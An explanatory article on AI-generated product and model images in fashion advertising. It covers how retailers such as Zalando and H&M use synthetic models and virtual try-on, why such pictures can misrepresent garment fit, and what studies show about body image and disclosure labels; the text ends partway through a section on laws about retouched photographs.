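# Disclosure rules for AI-generated product and model images in advertising

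## How do retailers make pictures of clothes and models with AI?

AI-generated advertising images are pictures of people, products or settings made wholly or partly by software, where a retailer would once have hired a photographer. Fashion brands were trying them in campaigns by 2023, and in 2026 some of Europe's largest online shops use them on ordinary product pages. A growing number of laws, along with marketplace and social network policies, set out when sellers must tell buyers that they use such images.

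Clothing retailers have a strong reason to use AI because online shops constantly need new pictures. A conventional shoot requires a model, a photographer, a stylist, a studio and a sample of each garment, and the retailer pays for all of them again with each new collection. Lifelike AI-generated images can cut the cost by 90% or more compared with a shoot with human models, according to the Reuters investigation *Fashion's AI era* (2026).

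An image generator is a neural network trained on a very large number of pictures. Most start with random visual noise and clean it up in steps until the image fits the operator's instructions, which can be a written description, a reference photograph or both. To change only part of a photograph, the operator marks the part to replace. The software keeps the rest and fills the marked area with new pixels that match the surrounding light and perspective.

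The training pictures for fashion tools include photo shoots, runway images, influencers' posts, scraped social media and shop catalogues, according to *How AI, Digital Doubles, and New Laws Are Rewriting Fashion and Beauty*, an overview of the trade by the law firm Foley. The software has therefore learned how dresses tend to look in fashion pictures. If the reference photograph doesn't show how a particular dress hangs in a given size, the software fills in something typical.

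### From a new background to a generated product

The mildest practice is to replace only the background, so that a photographed model in a photographed coat appears on a generated street. Shoppers learn little about the coat from the street, but a generated background can mislead them when they use it to judge the product, as when they estimate a sofa's size from the room around it.

A retailer can also keep the model and change the clothes. The Star's *'Only to complement'* reported in December 2025 that the Spanish chain Zara had begun to use AI to show real models in new outfits. The software starts from a single photograph of the model, keeps her face, pose and body shape, and replaces the clothing and background, according to heise's *AI images instead of fashion photography*. One session can yield many pictures with different colours, cuts or accessories. Changing the colour is fairly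 safe, but changing the cut is harder because the software has to work out how a garment would sit on a body that never wore it. Virtual try-on software does much the same with a shopper's own photograph, generating a picture of the shopper in a given garment. OpenAI added this feature to ChatGPT in October 2026, according to Retail-News' *OpenAI erweitert ChatGPT um eine virtuelle Anprobe für Kleidung* (2026).

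The opposite edit keeps the clothes and changes the person wearing them. Shereen Wu, a Taiwanese-American model, walked unpaid in a fashion show in October 2023 in a black dress by the designer Michael Costello. A few days later, she found a video of the show on Costello's Instagram account in which a white woman's face had replaced hers, according to The Star's *Rising concerns of AI use pushing human fashion models out* (2024).

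A digital replica, which the fashion trade calls a digital twin, is an AI-generated likeness of a real, recognisable person. The software generates new pictures of the person, often from body scans and face mapping, rather than editing one photograph. The pictures can show poses the person never struck and places they never visited. The Swedish chain H&M planned replicas of 30 models for 2025 and published the first pictures on 2 July of that year, with generated cityscapes in the background. FashionUnited's *H&M turns to AI ‘digital twins’ in new campaign* reports that the models own their replicas and receive a share of the revenue, and that H&M says it clearly tags the pictures. Heise gives a slightly different account of the pay, reporting that the models earn about as much as they would from a conventional shoot.

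Replicas are well suited to celebrity advertising, because the advertiser is paying for the celebrity's face. The Argentine start-up Delfi, which produces fashion campaigns with AI, has made replicas of Maxi López, Hernán Drago and Javier Calamaro, as Slotnisky (2026) reports in *Cómo Maxi López, Hernán Drago y Javier Calamaro se transformaron en modelos*.

A synthetic model is a realistic AI-generated human figure that depicts no identifiable real person. The best-known example comes from a two-page advertisement for the clothing brand Guess in the August 2025 issue of US *Vogue*. Marketing-Interactive's *AI is reshaping beauty, but can fashion keep its soul?* reports that social media users complained that no real person has such proportions. The London agency Seraphinne Vallora made two figures for the campaign, a blonde named Vivienne and a brunette named Anastasia, according to Mir in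 *As AI models go mainstream, fashion grapples with ethics*. *Vogue* responded to the backlash by saying that the pages were a paid placement, not editorial content.

The agency's founders argued that their work was no different from traditional retouched advertising. The comparison is reasonable for beauty standards, since retouchers were narrowing waists and smoothing skin long before image generators existed. It is weaker for the clothes, because a retoucher starts from a photograph of a real person wearing the garment, while a synthetic model has never worn it.

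Finally, software can generate the image of the product itself. The German drugstore chain dm is building a library of what it calls "visual twins" for SEINZ., its own brand for men. It can use these to produce pictures of the products and of people using them, and it expects to do without conventional shoots for large parts of its product photography, according to W&V's *So übersetzt dm seine Marke SEINZ. in ein KI-System* (2026). The accuracy of a generated picture depends on how carefully the company keeps the digital version faithful to the real product, whereas the product itself limits what a photograph can show.

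### How far the practice has spread

Zalando, Europe's largest online fashion retailer, reported that AI had generated 70% of its editorial images in late 2024. These are the styled pictures that accompany a trend or campaign, so the figure does not cover the plain product shots that shoppers use to check details such as a zip or hem. According to Mir, Matthias Haase, the company's vice president of content solutions, told Reuters that producing editorial images now took three or four days instead of six to eight weeks, and cost 90% less.

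The German retailer About You, which Zalando bought in July 2025, has begun using AI images on its product pages. It aims to make every product image in its shop with AI by the end of 2026 and expects the cost per product to fall from between 70 and 80 euros to about one euro, according to Halm, in *About You ersetzt Produktfotografie durch KI*. About You also sells the service to other retailers under the name Scayle Studios. *Zalando cerró dos estudios de fotos y recortó más de 340 puestos* (Salaverri, 2026), a Spanish-language account of the Reuters investigation, reports 130 clients and 190,000 generated outfits in a single month, according to a company spokesperson.

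According to the same account, in 2025 Zalando closed both of its photo studios in Berlin and one belonging to About You, in a restructuring that eliminated more than 340 jobs. Some of the employees moved to other jobs in the company, and Reuters did not establish that AI alone caused the departures.

Expensive brands have been more hesitant than cheap ones. Nagaland Post's *Fashion's AI era* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters investigation, reports that the Spanish chain Mango uses synthetic models at scale, while Moncler, which tried an AI-generated campaign in 2023, says it now uses none on its website or in its campaigns. Gucci caused a controversy in 2026 with AI-generated images on Instagram.

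Small sellers can also afford these tools. Atelier Noir, an online service, offers plans from 29 euros a month. The seller uploads one photograph of a garment lying flat, on a hanger or on a mannequin, and receives pictures and video clips of it worn by any of 86 AI-generated models in 160 settings. A photograph of a dress on a hanger shows very little of how it would fall from the shoulders or pull at the hips, so the software has to estimate much of what the buyer sees.

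What brands would like to do next is visible in their paperwork. Reuters interviewed 15 directors of model agencies and reviewed more than a dozen confidential contracts for photo shoots. Salaverri (2026), in *Marcas de moda piden en borradores de contratos usar imágenes de modelos*, sets out the terms:

- A casting sheet from Diesel asked models to accept the alteration of their facial features and body proportions, the exchange of faces between models, and the placing of one participant's face on another person's body. Diesel's owner, OTB, said the document was for a single campaign and did not reflect its usual contracts.
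- Calvin Klein asked to train AI tools, without extra pay, on images from which a model's face, scars and tattoos had gone. The company replied that it was testing and learning in a fast-changing field and that it respected the rules.
- Reale Actives, a skincare brand, sought the right to make replicas of models and use them for a year at no further cost. It said that it had replicated nobody and that a production partner had supplied the wording.
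- L'Oréal asked for the right to retouch and adapt products, packaging and shades with AI. It did not comment on that clause, and said that its usual post-production tools do not alter the image of the models.

All of these were unsigned drafts, so they are good evidence of what the companies' lawyers thought worth asking for, but not of what any published picture contains. Most of the clauses concern the model's rights, and the press has mainly treated them as a labour story, but two also matter to shoppers. If software changes the proportions of the body inside a pair of jeans, it changes how the jeans appear to fit. If it changes the shade of a lipstick, the buyer may receive a different colour from the one she chose.

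### Two questions, and what a label can answer

An AI-made advertisement raises two separate questions: whether the person or scene is real, and whether the picture shows the product accurately. A dress can be shown accurately on an AI-generated model, or inaccurately in a photograph of a real woman. The question of accuracy is also much older than AI, since a stylist can make a loose dress look fitted by clipping it behind the model's back.

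Companies that sell image generators treat accuracy as a feature. Black Forest Labs and Graswald AI announced TEXTUR 1 in *Fashion production enters its next generation* (2026), a press release of 2 December, and advertised pictures of clothes on models that are "true to the garment". This is a vendor's promise, not a measurement, but it suggests that not every generator already produces such pictures.

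Most disclosures are origin disclosures, which state that a picture was made or altered with AI. An origin disclosure does not indicate whether the product is shown accurately. The Guess advertisement had one in small print at the top of the page, which read "Produced by Seraphinne Vallora on AI", according to Aperture's *Fashion Photography’s AI Reckoning*. A reader who found it could work out that the woman might not exist, but would learn nothing about how the dress was cut.

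An origin disclosure can be a visible label or a machine-readable mark. A visible label is a notice people can see without tools, such as a line of small print or the words "AI-generated" on the picture. A machine-readable mark is metadata or a watermark that software can read but viewers cannot see. Metadata is information stored in the image file alongside the picture, and a screenshot does not preserve it. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels themselves and tends to survive longer. These marks help a shopper directly only if the website or app she is using reads them and displays a notice.

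FashionUnited reports that almost 90% of consumers in research by Getty Images wanted brands to disclose AI-generated images. Getty licenses photographs, so it has a commercial interest in that result. The question was also about disclosure in general, so the result doesn't show whether people want to know about an AI-generated model, an AI-generated dress or both.

### Four test pictures

Four imaginary advertisements keep the two questions apart. In each of them the seller offers a real product that a buyer can order.

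| Test picture | What it shows | Is the person real? | Does it show the product as it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An invented woman wears a real dress, shown accurately. | No | Yes |
| B | A recognisable model's digital replica wears a dress she never put on. The dress itself looks as it does in life. | The model exists, but she did not pose | Yes |
| C | A photographed model wears a generated garment that fits better than the real one. | Yes | No |
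| D | A generated picture of the product alone looks better than the product. | There is no person | No |

Picture A is an advertisement like Guess's, with the clothes carefully reproduced. Picture B resembles H&M's replicas, and it contains a falsehood that A does not, because a viewer may believe that a woman she recognises chose the dress or at least wore it. Whether the real model agreed matters a great deal to her, but it does not affect how accurately the picture shows the dress.

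Picture C is what Zara's method would produce if the software made the garment look better than it is. It is probably the hardest of the four for a shopper to catch, because the face, hands and pose were photographed and look right. The label "AI-generated" would be a weak warning because it would also apply to A, where the buyer gets exactly the dress she saw.

D involves no person, so a rule that applies only to artificial people does not cover it. A marketplace can instead require sellers to show real photographs of their goods, as Etsy began to do in October 2026, according to Retail-News' *Etsy verschärft KI-Regeln* (2026).

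## Can a picture of a garment on a synthetic body mislead buyers about fit?

It can, even when the seller doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Test picture A is assumed to show a real dress accurately on an invented woman. That accuracy is hard to achieve because fit depends on the measurements of both the garment and the body, and most of the software works from pictures alone.

### How virtual try-on works

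A virtual try-on picture can show a shopper who has uploaded a photograph or a synthetic model on a product page. The software does much the same in both cases. One such system, described in the paper *CORAL* (2026), takes a photograph of the person, a photograph of the garment, an estimate of the person's pose and three masks. A mask is a map that marks part of a picture. The three masks mark the garment in its own photograph, the clothes the person is already wearing, and the area the software may repaint.

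The software then works through four steps:

1. It blanks out the old clothes and some of the area around them.
2. It converts the pictures into a compressed numerical form and fills the blank area with random noise.
3. As it cleans up the noise, it matches each patch of the blank area to the relevant patches of the garment photograph, so that the collar ends up at the neck and the cuffs at the wrists. *Voost* (2025) describes this matching as a key challenge.
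4. It converts the result back into an ordinary picture.

*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues, 2026) describes how older systems stretched a flat picture of the garment over the body and then blended it in. The newest commercial image editors, such as Google's Nano Banana Pro, need only a photograph of the garment, a photograph of the body and a written instruction.

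The inputs in *CORAL* don't include garment size, fabric weight or stretch, so the software cannot calculate how the cloth would hang and can only draw something typical. Simulation software can calculate this. For example, *LUIVITON* (2025) drapes a three-dimensional garment over a three-dimensional body, adjusts the garment's size and lets the operator set the fabric's stiffness. But someone first has to build a digital version of the garment. Ning, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FitVTON* that commercial simulators need expert work for this, which makes them hard to use at scale.

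### One shirt on two bodies

Without measurements, the software tends to draw clothes that fit. Ning and colleagues attribute this partly to public training datasets, which mostly show tall, slim professional models. In *FIT*, Karras, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that the data also lack examples with exact sizes, especially of garments far too large or too small for the wearer. A system trained without pictures of extra-large shirts on extra-small people has little basis for drawing them.

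The clothes a person wears in the original photograph can also affect the result. The mask usually follows their outline, and *FitControler* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that this biases the software towards drawing the new garment in the old one's shape. A T-shirt may therefore look loose only because the shopper was photographed in a loose jumper. Google's help page for its try-on tool advises users to wear fitted clothing because very baggy outfits may distort the result. US users who create a digital version of themselves from a selfie can also enter their usual size. This makes the body shape more accurate but does not give the software the dimensions of the garment on sale.

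Describing the sizes in words does not solve the problem either. When Ning and colleagues gave Nano Banana written descriptions of garment and body size, it still drew what they call a "neutral fit" on different bodies.

Suppose a woven cotton shirt is 52 cm wide across the chest when laid flat, so it measures 104 cm around. Its ease, or spare room, is that figure minus the wearer's chest measurement. Suppose also that the software draws about 10 cm of ease on every body.

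| | First shopper | Second shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Chest measurement | 88 cm | 100 cm |
| Real shirt, all the way round | 104 cm | 104 cm |
| Real ease | 16 cm | 4 cm |
| Ease in the generated picture | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Shirt that would match the picture | 98 cm | 110 cm |

The picture is accurate only for someone with a 94 cm chest. A smaller shopper sees a neat shirt and receives a baggy one, while a larger shopper sees a comfortable shirt and receives one that may pull at the buttons when she reaches forward. Fabric matters too, since 4 cm of ease might be plenty in a stretchy jersey and too little in stiff cotton, and the software has no information about either fabric.

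A shop that photographs a real woman can print her height and the size she is wearing, and a shopper can compare herself with those figures. A synthetic model has measurements only if the software used them to generate the picture. Otherwise, a caption saying that she is 178 cm tall and wears a medium would be meaningless.

### Which details go wrong

*Beyond Global Realism* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) divides the accuracy of a try-on picture into seven properties and grades each from 1 to 5, where 3 means a noticeable discrepancy. Most of its authors work for Alibaba's shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. A fast version of Qwen-Image-Edit, an open image editor, averaged 4.04 for silhouette, which includes length. It did worse on structure and decoration, such as pockets, panels and visible zips (3.08), on small details such as buttons (3.05) and on logos (2.23). Extra training raised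 every score, though logos reached only 2.80. The scores came from an AI grader that agreed with human experts on whether a property was good or poor about 77% of the time, so small differences between them mean little.

Errors in length are hard to spot in a single picture. *Improving and Inspecting Cross-View Consistency in Design-Print Virtual Try-On* (2026) compares generated front and side views of the same garment. Some pairs differed in length, neckline or cuffs, so at least one view in each of those pairs was wrong. A shopper who saw only that view would have had no reason to doubt it. Hirakawa and colleagues found that even people checking try-on pictures had trouble judging length from the garment photograph alone, so they gave their raters a photograph of a real person wearing the garment. A shop that has replaced its photo shoot with generated images does not have such a photograph.

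AI image editors can also get the scale of a print or lace pattern wrong. Sellers of formal gowns often supply a full-length photograph and several close-ups, but the editors are not told how far each one is magnified, according to Yang and Liu (2026) in *Scale-Aware Reference Attention for Mannequin-to-Model Gown Generation*. They tested Nano Banana Pro at its highest resolution on photographs of 20 gowns on mannequins, and two AI graders judged that it lost or redrew fine detail on 14 of them. A buyer who zooms in may see convincing lace that differs from the lace on the actual gown. A floral print could also come out too large or too small because the editor lacks the magnification.

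Drape and opacity are harder still, because a flat photograph contains little information about them. *WearWow* (2026) reports that older open systems turned complex fabrics into flat, plastic-like surfaces, which would hide the difference between a stiff cloth and a soft one. None of the seven properties that Zhang and colleagues grade covers opacity. If a white blouse is photographed against a white wall, the image barely shows whether skin or underwear would be visible through it, so the software has to generate that detail with little to base it on.

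The most obvious errors are probably the least harmful. *LPH-VTON* (2026) shows an older system drawing a dress as a pair of trousers, which no shopper would miss. Shoppers are much less likely to notice a missing waist seam or a zip replaced by buttons, although both affect how a garment fits and how the wearer gets into it. Whether an error makes an advertisement unlawful depends largely on whether it is material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's decision.

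### What the quality scores compare

Developers publish quality scores for their systems, and a retailer could easily take a good one as proof that the pictures are accurate. *Clothing agnostic Pre-inpainting Virtual Try-ON* (2025) describes the three most common:

- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in matching areas of two pictures. A higher score means that they are more alike.
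- LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from two pictures. A lower score means that they are more alike.
- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the overall statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of a set of real ones. Lower is better, but the score does not apply to any single picture.

SSIM and LPIPS score a generated image by comparing it with a real photograph of the same person in the same garment. Researchers usually start with a photograph of a dressed model, blank out the clothes and have the software redraw them. The clothes generally fitted the model, so a system that draws a good fit on everybody can score very well.

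The scores can also miss obvious errors. When Yang and Liu blurred real photographs of gowns, SSIM improved from 0.733 for the sharp originals to 0.766 for the most blurred versions, even though blurring removed details a buyer would zoom in to see. Hirakawa and colleagues collected 431,800 human ratings of pictures from 14 try-on systems and compared the resulting ranking with the one each score produced. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.150 for SSIM and 0.406 for LPIPS. The correlation between two groups of human raters was about 0.76.

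Hirakawa and colleagues then trained their own scorer on the ratings, and it matches human opinion much more closely. But the raters classed each picture as natural, slightly unnatural or unnatural. They did not judge whether it showed the fit correctly, and both pictures of the cotton shirt would look natural to them.

### Adding measurements

Ning and colleagues tested fit directly by photographing ten people of different builds in 14 medium-sized garments, then having several systems generate pictures of the same combinations. An AI grader compared each generated picture with the real photograph and scored its fit alone from 1 to 5. Nano Banana averaged 2.82, while FitVTON, which Ning and colleagues built and trained partly on simulated clothes, averaged 3.08. Twenty participants also chose FitVTON's picture as the closest match most often, in 33% of cases compared with 26% for Nano Banana.

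For tops, Nano Banana scored 3.75 for the absence of visible flaws, such as unnatural wrinkles, but only 2.86 for matching the real silhouette. Shoppers would see little in its pictures to make them suspicious, even when the shape was wrong. The usual image-quality scores did not indicate fit either. CatVTON, an older open system, had a better FID than FitVTON on a standard set of fashion pictures (9.97 against 13.64) but scored much lower for fit (2.30).

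Other researchers have tried simpler ways to control fit. FitControler lets the user choose a slim, regular or loose T-shirt, but these are broad categories learned from men's clothes. *Diffusion Model-Based Size Variable Virtual Try-On Technology and Evaluation Method* (2025) makes a different mask for each garment size and checks the steps between sizes against international standards. FitVTON relies on 16 typical body shapes and cannot yet work in centimetres, so it could show that the second shopper's shirt is tighter than the first's, but not that she has exactly 4 cm to spare.

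The FIT collection of Karras and colleagues may help close this gap. Bochman (2026) reports in *Google Research and UW's FIT* that it contains 1.13 million examples with exact body and garment measurements. Bochman, who writes for the try-on software vendor FASHN, concedes that today's products show style well but fall short on sizing. A seller would still have to give the software correct measurements for every size of every garment.

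### Returns and disappointment

Online shoppers were returning clothes in large numbers before AI-generated pictures became common. US shoppers returned 15.8% of their retail purchases by value in 2025, and 19.3% of their online purchases, according to National Retail Federation figures in PYMNTS's *Retailers Bet on AI Fitting Rooms to Slash Costly Returns*. Those figures cover all goods, but for clothes, the wrong size is an obvious reason for returns. In *SiCo* (2024), a small trial of a try-on tool, 39 of the 48 participants gave it as a reason.

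The best evidence that better information helps comes from *The Value of Fit Information in Online Retail*, by Santiago Gallino and Antonio Moreno. In randomised experiments, they gave only some of an online shop's customers access to a virtual fitting room. Access increased sales and the value of orders, reduced the cost of returns, and made customers less likely to order one garment in several sizes.

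These results do not carry over to most AI-generated pictures. Customers of the shop, a large Latin American clothing retailer, entered their own measurements to create a virtual mannequin, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Value of Certainty*. The tool also recommended a size. The experiments therefore support giving shoppers information about fit, which a picture made without measurements does not contain.

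Vendors and retailers make much bigger claims for the newer tools:

- JD Tech Talk's *How AI‑Generated Virtual Try‑On Boosted Fashion Sales by 80%+*, an account by the Chinese retailer JD of its own system, reports that the share of shoppers who placed an order rose by more than 80%.
- Returns at Zalando fell by 40% after a test in April 2023, according to a company director whom Style3D's *How Is Global AI Virtual Try-On Adoption Transforming Retail E-Commerce in 2026?* cites. Style3D sells software for designing and simulating clothes.
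- DRESSX's *AI Virtual Try-On Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than one million shoppers and says that try-on leads them to buy more often. DRESSX sells try-on too.

JD's figure is more credible than a simple before-and-after count because it comes from controlled comparisons. But a rise in orders cannot show that the pictures were accurate, because a picture that flatters the garment would also sell more of it. Returns are a better test, but the evidence on them is more limited. EMARKETER's *Retailers rely on virtual try-on to curb returns, boost conversions* reports lower returns as an aim of the try-on feature Levi's is developing, not as a measured result. Comparing returns of the same garment sold with a generated picture and with a photograph would settle the question, but none of these figures comes from such a comparison.

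Retailers may also have mixed feelings about accuracy. The Interline, a fashion technology publication, argues that try-on tools that served shoppers well could reduce the industry's total revenue.

### Photographs can mislead too

Ordinary photographs can also mislead buyers about fit, so it would be unfair to compare generated pictures with an ideal photograph. Stylists can clip a loose garment to make it look fitted, and retouchers can smooth out creases that would have shown where a dress was tight. A photograph also shows one size on one body, so buyers with a different build can learn little from it about fit.

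The older tricks distort less, however. A photograph of a clipped dress still shows the dress's real length, print and buttons, and the stylist knows what she changed. A generated picture can get any of these details wrong, and the seller may not know which. If the dress was clipped in the reference photograph, the software will also copy the clipped shape onto every synthetic model.

The strongest argument for generated pictures is that they could show each garment on many more bodies than a shop could afford to photograph. NewsNation's *Google's AI virtual try-on tool lets you shop from home with ease* reports a Google survey in which 42% of online shoppers did not feel that clothing models represented them and 59% were dissatisfied because of unmet expectations. Google responded by photographing real people in sizes from XXS to XXXL and using AI to dress them in merchants' clothes. A shopper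 can use such pictures to judge whether she likes a skirt's colour and general shape on someone built like her.

It is less certain that a buyer can judge fit from these images. Google's *About apparel virtual try-on* tells merchants that the technology can accurately display how clothing drapes, clings and stretches across different body types. Yet Google's support pages, as quoted by the fitting-tools blog CheckMyFit, warn that the generated image "does not indicate fit, suggest a size, or indicate size availability". The warning matters most when a shop shows a garment on a range of bodies. If the software draws the same comfortable fit on all of them, the pictures together suggest that the garment fits everyone, which is more misleading than one photograph of a slim model.

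Pictures made from real measurements would avoid this. A shop could show the cotton shirt in a medium on both bodies, loose on one and close-fitting on the other, and print each body's chest measurement underneath. A shopper could then measure her own chest to see which body is closer to hers.

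## Do synthetic models affect how viewers feel about their bodies, and does a label help?

A shopper looking at a shirt on a product page also sees the model's body and may compare it with her own. The few experiments so far suggest that pictures of AI-generated women leave female viewers slightly less satisfied with their bodies, much as photographs of real women do. Telling viewers that the women are AI-generated does not seem to prevent this. The harm also does not depend on whether the picture misleads anyone about the product. Test picture A shows its dress accurately but could still make a viewer feel worse about herself.

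### Social comparison

Psychologists usually explain the effect through social comparison. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people who lack an objective measure judge themselves against other people. He also thought they prefer to compare themselves with people fairly similar to them, so a casual runner looks at a friend's times rather than the Olympic record. Looks have no objective measure, but the preference for similar people seems not to hold for them. People constantly compare themselves with models, actors and influencers who look nothing like them, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026).

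An upward comparison is a comparison with someone more attractive. The viewer sees a picture of a very slim woman, compares her own body with it, notices the difference and feels worse. After enough such pictures, she may also internalise the thin ideal, adopting it as her own standard and applying it even when she isn't looking at a picture.

If this account is right, people who habitually compare themselves with others should react more strongly. *Self-comparison with influencers but not general Instagram use* (2025) tested this by showing 327 college women pictures of fit, thin and plus-size bodies on their phones. Their reactions varied with how much they compared themselves with influencers, but not with their general Instagram use.

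Exposure in such experiments can be very short, but it usually has a measurable effect. In *Does Exposure to Thin Ideal Bodies Increase Self-Disgust?*, participants looked at 15 photographs of slim young women for ten seconds each, two and a half minutes in all. In 2002, Groesz, Levine and Murnen pooled 25 experiments on thin models in the media and found that seeing them lowered women's body satisfaction by about 0.31 standard deviations on average. At that size, about 62% of the women who saw thin models would be less satisfied with their bodies than the average woman who saw something else. This effect is small, and these experiments don't measure the effect of seeing such pictures for years.

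### Experiments with AI-generated people

Hangrui Tian, Jennifer Harriger and colleagues at Pepperdine University ran the most careful comparison of AI-generated and real women so far. *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they paired Instagram pictures of AI-generated influencers with photographs of little-known human ones. The women in each pair had similar colouring and poses and showed about the same amount of skin. The researchers used student ratings to choose 20 pairs, then divided 303 American women aged 18 to 74 into groups that saw the AI-generated influencers, the human ones, or pictures of houses and rooms.

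Seeing either kind of influencer left the women modestly more dissatisfied with their bodies than seeing the houses did. Neither kind affected their satisfaction with their faces or their interest in cosmetic surgery, and age made little difference to how they responded to the two kinds. The researchers did not mention that any of the influencers were computer-generated, so the result applies to unlabeled pictures.

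Two experiments from 2023, which Dolan also summarises, had conflicting results. In one, both the human and the virtual influencer made viewers more anxious about their appearance, but the human had the stronger effect. Participants had been told that the virtual influencer was computer-generated, which may have weakened her effect. But the experiment used only one influencer of each kind, so the difference could just as easily come from the two women chosen. The other experiment, with more than 400 participants, found that virtual influencers reduced well-being at least as much as human ones.

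*Filtering Trust* (2026) is a more direct test of disclosure. The researchers showed 296 women who regularly used social media ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators. They told half the women, chosen at random, about AI's role in making the pictures. Satisfaction fell in both groups on both measures of body image, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.117 and p = 0.693). However, the informed women clearly lost more trust in technology than the others.

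A study of that size could have missed a small benefit. It also had no group that saw neutral pictures, so some of the fall might have come from answering questions about one's body twice. The Pepperdine experiment makes it less likely that this explains the whole fall, because it found a difference between viewing influencers and viewing houses.

Kaplan (2025), in *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students*, found no significant differences between groups shown celebrity pictures, AI-generated celebrity pictures, travel pictures and AI-generated travel pictures. This is weak evidence that AI-generated people are harmless, because the thesis had only 125 participants, or about 31 per group. A simple comparison of two groups that small would miss an effect of 0.31 standard deviations about three times in four.

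The effect also depends on how the figure looks. In *Designed to Inspire or to Compare*, Lin and Bi (2026) showed a virtual influencer's posts to 174 American women and found that her body shape and visible wealth together influenced how far viewers internalised the ideal. Popa, in a master's thesis, found that very human-looking virtual influencers lowered women's satisfaction with their appearance and made them more inclined to buy. If that holds more widely, advertisers have little commercial reason to avoid the effect.

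The evidence is still thin. These experiments measured immediate reactions, almost entirely in women, and mostly to influencers or celebrities. Product pages may affect viewers differently. A shopper looking at a coat may pay less attention to the woman wearing it, but she may also see dozens of models in an evening, and the shop is inviting her to imagine herself in their clothes.

Virtual try-on poses a related problem because the body in the picture is supposed to be the shopper's own. If the software slims her, she may compare herself with a better-looking version of herself. There is little research on this. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* surveyed 302 children in Mexico and found an average body-satisfaction score of 2.1 among those with high exposure to generative AI, against 3.0 among those with low exposure. But a survey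 taken at one moment cannot show whether the exposure or the dissatisfaction came first, and children who already dislike how they look may be keener to generate other versions of themselves.

### The bodies that image generators draw

A synthetic model could have any body, but image generators tend to produce a narrow range unless the operator asks for something else. In June 2024, *The Washington Post* asked Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for pictures of a "beautiful woman". According to SmarterArticles, every picture showed a thin woman, 9% showed women with dark skin and 2% showed visible signs of ageing.

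Plainer requests are a fairer test than ones that use the word "beautiful", which invites a stereotype. Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish asked the same three generators for female and male bodies, including athletes' bodies, in a study they discuss in *How AI’s distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia* (2026). According to the University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025), they coded 300 pictures and found that the athletes were far more likely than the others to have very low body fat and sharply defined muscles.

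*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) covers many more pictures, 5,984 in total. Some prompts went straight to an image generator, while a language model first expanded others into fuller descriptions. Lighter skin and younger faces dominated the 1,200 pictures that human raters assessed. Prompts for features that people stereotypically consider ugly also tended to produce more sexualised pictures. An advertiser who asks for an ordinary-looking woman may therefore not get an ordinary picture.

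None of these audits shows what retailers publish. A retailer can ask for a 60-year-old woman in a size 20, reject the first ten results and ask again. But a small seller who picks from Atelier Noir's ready-made models is limited to the range the vendor offers.

The bias also affects how to read the Pepperdine experiment, which matched each AI-generated woman with a real woman of similar appearance. Matching is the right way to test whether being artificial makes a difference in itself, but it cannot show whether AI-generated models are, on average, closer to the ideal than the photographed models they replace. There is some reason to suspect that they might be. In *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, people attracted to women rated nude pictures and found AI-generated figures less realistic than photographs of real women but more attractive.

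Fashion photography already sets a demanding standard without synthetic models. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research shows fashion’s “plus-size” models are still smaller than the average*, the typical female fashion model has remained exceptionally thin for 25 years, and even "plus-size" models are smaller than the average American woman. Replacing very thin human models with very thin synthetic ones may not change much for viewers.

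Synthetic models do remove a physical limit, because a generator doesn't start from a real skeleton as a retoucher does.

### Levi's and the case for more diverse models

The same freedom could let retailers show bodies that fashion photography usually leaves out. Levi Strauss & Co., the American jeans company, made this argument on 22 March 2023, when it announced a trial with Lalaland.ai, an Amsterdam company that makes AI-generated models. Levi's planned to use them alongside human models in its online shop to show a wider mix of races, ages, sizes and body types. Amy Gershkoff Bolles, who led its emerging technology strategy, argued that it would be impossible to have human models for every combination, according to Marketing Beat's *Levi’s will experiment with AI-generated models to ‘increase diversity’*.

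Grigonis (2023) reports in *After backlash, Levi’s says AI-generated models ‘to increase diversity’ won’t replace real* that critics said Levi's should instead pay a more diverse group of human models. Six days after the announcement, the company added a correction to *LS&Co. Partners with Lalaland.ai* (Levi Strauss & Co., 2023), saying that it does not see the trial "as a means to advance diversity" or as a substitute for real action. It also said that it was not cutting back its plans for live shoots.

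The critics were right that an AI-generated picture of a Black woman earns a Black model nothing. According to Value the Markets' *AI-generated fashion models could bring more diversity to the industry*, women of colour have long found it harder to enter modelling, and AI could undo some of their recent gains. Bolles's argument is sound only for combinations that a shop could not reasonably photograph. Companies could hire more large or older models for ordinary shoots, and those that generate them instead are choosing to save money.

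Viewers might benefit from seeing a wider range of bodies. *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes* reports two randomised experiments with 90 and 96 women. For 15 minutes, participants did a memory task with photographs of normal-weight women, either unaltered or edited to make the women look underweight or overweight. Afterwards, those who had seen the normal-weight or overweight versions felt more satisfied with their own size than those who had seen the underweight ones.

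Some of the larger bodies were produced by editing, so a picture evidently doesn't have to show a real body to make a viewer feel better. This fits the results on harm. If a slim synthetic woman can make viewers less satisfied with their bodies, an ordinary-looking one should be able to avoid or even reverse the effect. But viewers may question a brand's motive and find it hypocritical to celebrate real bodies with invented ones. SMU's *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help* describes this reaction.

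### Laws on retouched photographs

Before image generators became common, several countries used labels on retouched photographs to try to address unrealistic bodies in advertising. Those labels are the closest precedent for labeling synthetic models.

Israel's law, passed in 2012, bans models with a body mass index below 18.5 and requires a label on pictures altered with editing software, according to *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*, a review of public health measures. Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a woman 1.75 m tall would need to weigh at least 57 kg.

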